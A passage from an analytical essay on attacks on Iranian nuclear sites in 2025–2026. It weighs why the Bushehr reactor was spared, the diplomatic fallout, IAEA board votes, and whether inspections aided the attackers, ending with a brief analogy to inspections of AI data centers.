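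The Bushehr reactor was not hit in June 2025. An Israeli military spokesman said Israel had hit the site, but an official then called the statement a mistake. In 2026, attacks came closer. The IAEA lists four attacks on the site that Iran reported in March and April, though press accounts give partly different dates. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 meters from the reactor. After studying images taken on 5 April, the IAEA said the plant was undamaged but one strike had landed 75 meters from its perimeter, according to Report's *IAEA* (2026).

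It isn't clear that anyone was aiming at the plant. AP's *What to know about Iran’s Bushehr nuclear power plant* (2026) notes that the area also has a navy base, an airport with military uses and air defenses. After the first reported hit on the grounds, in mid-March, Grossi said that the damage didn't look very significant and that a drone seemed to have caused it. No independent expert had examined the damage.

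The law is only one possible reason the reactor survived. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA under the same safeguards agreement. The strikes of June 2025 affected at least eight of them and left 13 unaffected. Inspectors couldn't check the condition of the remaining one, a new enrichment plant. The table compares some of these facilities.

| Facility | Danger of radiation | Russian staff | Value for a weapons program | June 2025 |
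|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Mostly local | No | High | Hit |
| Khondab research reactor, unfinished | None, no nuclear material | No | Possible source of plutonium | Hit |
| Tehran research reactor | Some, in a large city | No | Low | Spared |
| Karun power plant, barely begun | None | No | Low | Spared |
| Bushehr power reactor | Very high | Yes | Low | Spared |

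All these facilities were declared, so declaration can't explain why the attackers spared some and hit others. Weapons value is consistent with every row of the table, although there was little to destroy at Karun. Bushehr also had greater international acceptance, but that is hard to separate from its low weapons value, since governments accepted the reactor partly because it was of little use for weapons. The same selection problem made the IMF's signatories look so compliant.

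Fear of radiation would have protected Bushehr even from an attacker who did not care about the law. A breach of the working reactor could contaminate the Gulf, which supplies most of the drinking water in several Arab states that host American forces. Iraq's raids on the site in the 1980s support this explanation. The plant was civilian then too, and Iran belonged to the NPT, but the reactors were unfinished and contained no fuel. However, Iraq was fighting a long war for survival, and its leaders may have cared less about legality than the attackers of 2025 did.

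The presence of Russian staff may also have helped protect the Bushehr plant. Vladimir Putin said in June 2025 that Israel had agreed to keep them safe. About 480 Russians were still at the plant in mid-March 2026. Another 163 had gone home by the end of the month, and two more groups were about to follow, according to Reuters' *Rosatom* (2026). By August, Rosatom planned to bring its staff there back up to 100, according to Press TV's *Russia's Rosatom plans to increase staff at Iran’s Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). The reactor survived their departure, so they were probably not its main protection. Foreign workers' presence had not prevented a 1987 Iraqi raid on the plant, which killed a West German engineer.

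On 17 May 2026 a drone damaged an electrical installation at another Gulf nuclear plant, Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use diesel generators for backup, as the IAEA's Grossi told his board. The plant was damaged in the war even though the Emirates had renounced enrichment altogether and had about as good a nonproliferation record as any country with a new nuclear program.

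### What the attackers paid abroad

The attackers faced far heavier consequences from Iran than from other countries. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, and Iran also fired on an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it also attacked several Arab countries. Three days after the first Israeli strikes, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. The Security Council passed no resolution condemning the strikes, whereas in 1981 it had unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq.

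Iran's poor legal standing may explain some of this difference, but the United States was one of the attackers this time and could have vetoed any Security Council condemnation. The relevant rule was also easy to dispute. Under older resolutions of the IAEA's General Conference, where all members vote, an attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the principles of the UN Charter. A government that thinks a facility serves a weapons program can argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

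Iran sought a clearer rule against such attacks. In September 2025 it proposed a resolution to the General Conference prohibiting them, but withdrew it, citing American pressure. A year later it asked the conference to consider banning attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities under safeguards.

Meanwhile, the IAEA's board became somewhat more critical of Iran.

| Board vote on Iran | In favor | Against | Abstaining |
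|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025, before the strikes | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The trend is weak evidence of changing opinion, because the board's membership changes and the resolutions differed, but it does suggest that the attackers lost little support on the board. The September vote was the first referral of Iran to the Security Council in 20 years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, and only Russia, China and Niger voted against it. But Russia and China can veto new sanctions, and international law had become a weak restraint on both Iran and its attackers. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

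### Did inspection help the attackers?

Iran has long suspected that inspectors help its enemies. After the drone attack on the Karaj workshop in 2021, its officials asked whether saboteurs had used the IAEA's cameras. The agency categorically rejected the idea and let Iranian experts examine a sample camera.

The best-documented incident took place at Fordow on 14 May 2025, a month before the war. The IAEA acknowledges that inspectors took some pages about the design of part of the plant's interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The agency returned them on 26 May and expressed regret for the oversight, but it maintains that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that no confidential information leaked. Iran called the incident a breach of the safeguards agreement and barred the two inspectors involved. The IAEA considers the ban unjustified.

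No public evidence shows that the attackers used these pages or any other secret inspection data. They had many other sources. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002 and Fordow since 2009, American planners had studied Fordow for years, and Israel had agents inside Iran. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the war began before inspectors could visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. Iran says the plant also came under attack, which would mean the attackers found it without the inspectors' help.

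Inspections could be more useful to an attacker after a strike than before it. American estimates of the damage in June 2025 ranged from a delay of a few months to about two years, and inspectors who visited Fordow's underground halls could find out which was closer. Gharibabadi said in November 2026 that the IAEA's request for access was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Even if the inspectors were not spies, the United States would learn from their honest report to the board whether it had to bomb again.

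The IAEA replies that safeguards are a legal duty and that feeling threatened doesn't entitle Iran to suspend them. It has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. In November 2026 it proposed that inspectors return gradually, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's board can't promise that nobody will attack the sites inspectors visit, since the United States is a member.

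Iran's choices since June 2025 fit its stated fear, though they would also fit a government that was hiding something. Before the second war, it let inspectors into nearly every site that had not been bombed, but none that had. Inspectors visited Bushehr in June and September 2026 but no other Iranian facility. If the sponsor of an AI project reacted to sabotage the same way, inspectors would keep access to harmless data centers but lose it at the ones that had frightened the rival.
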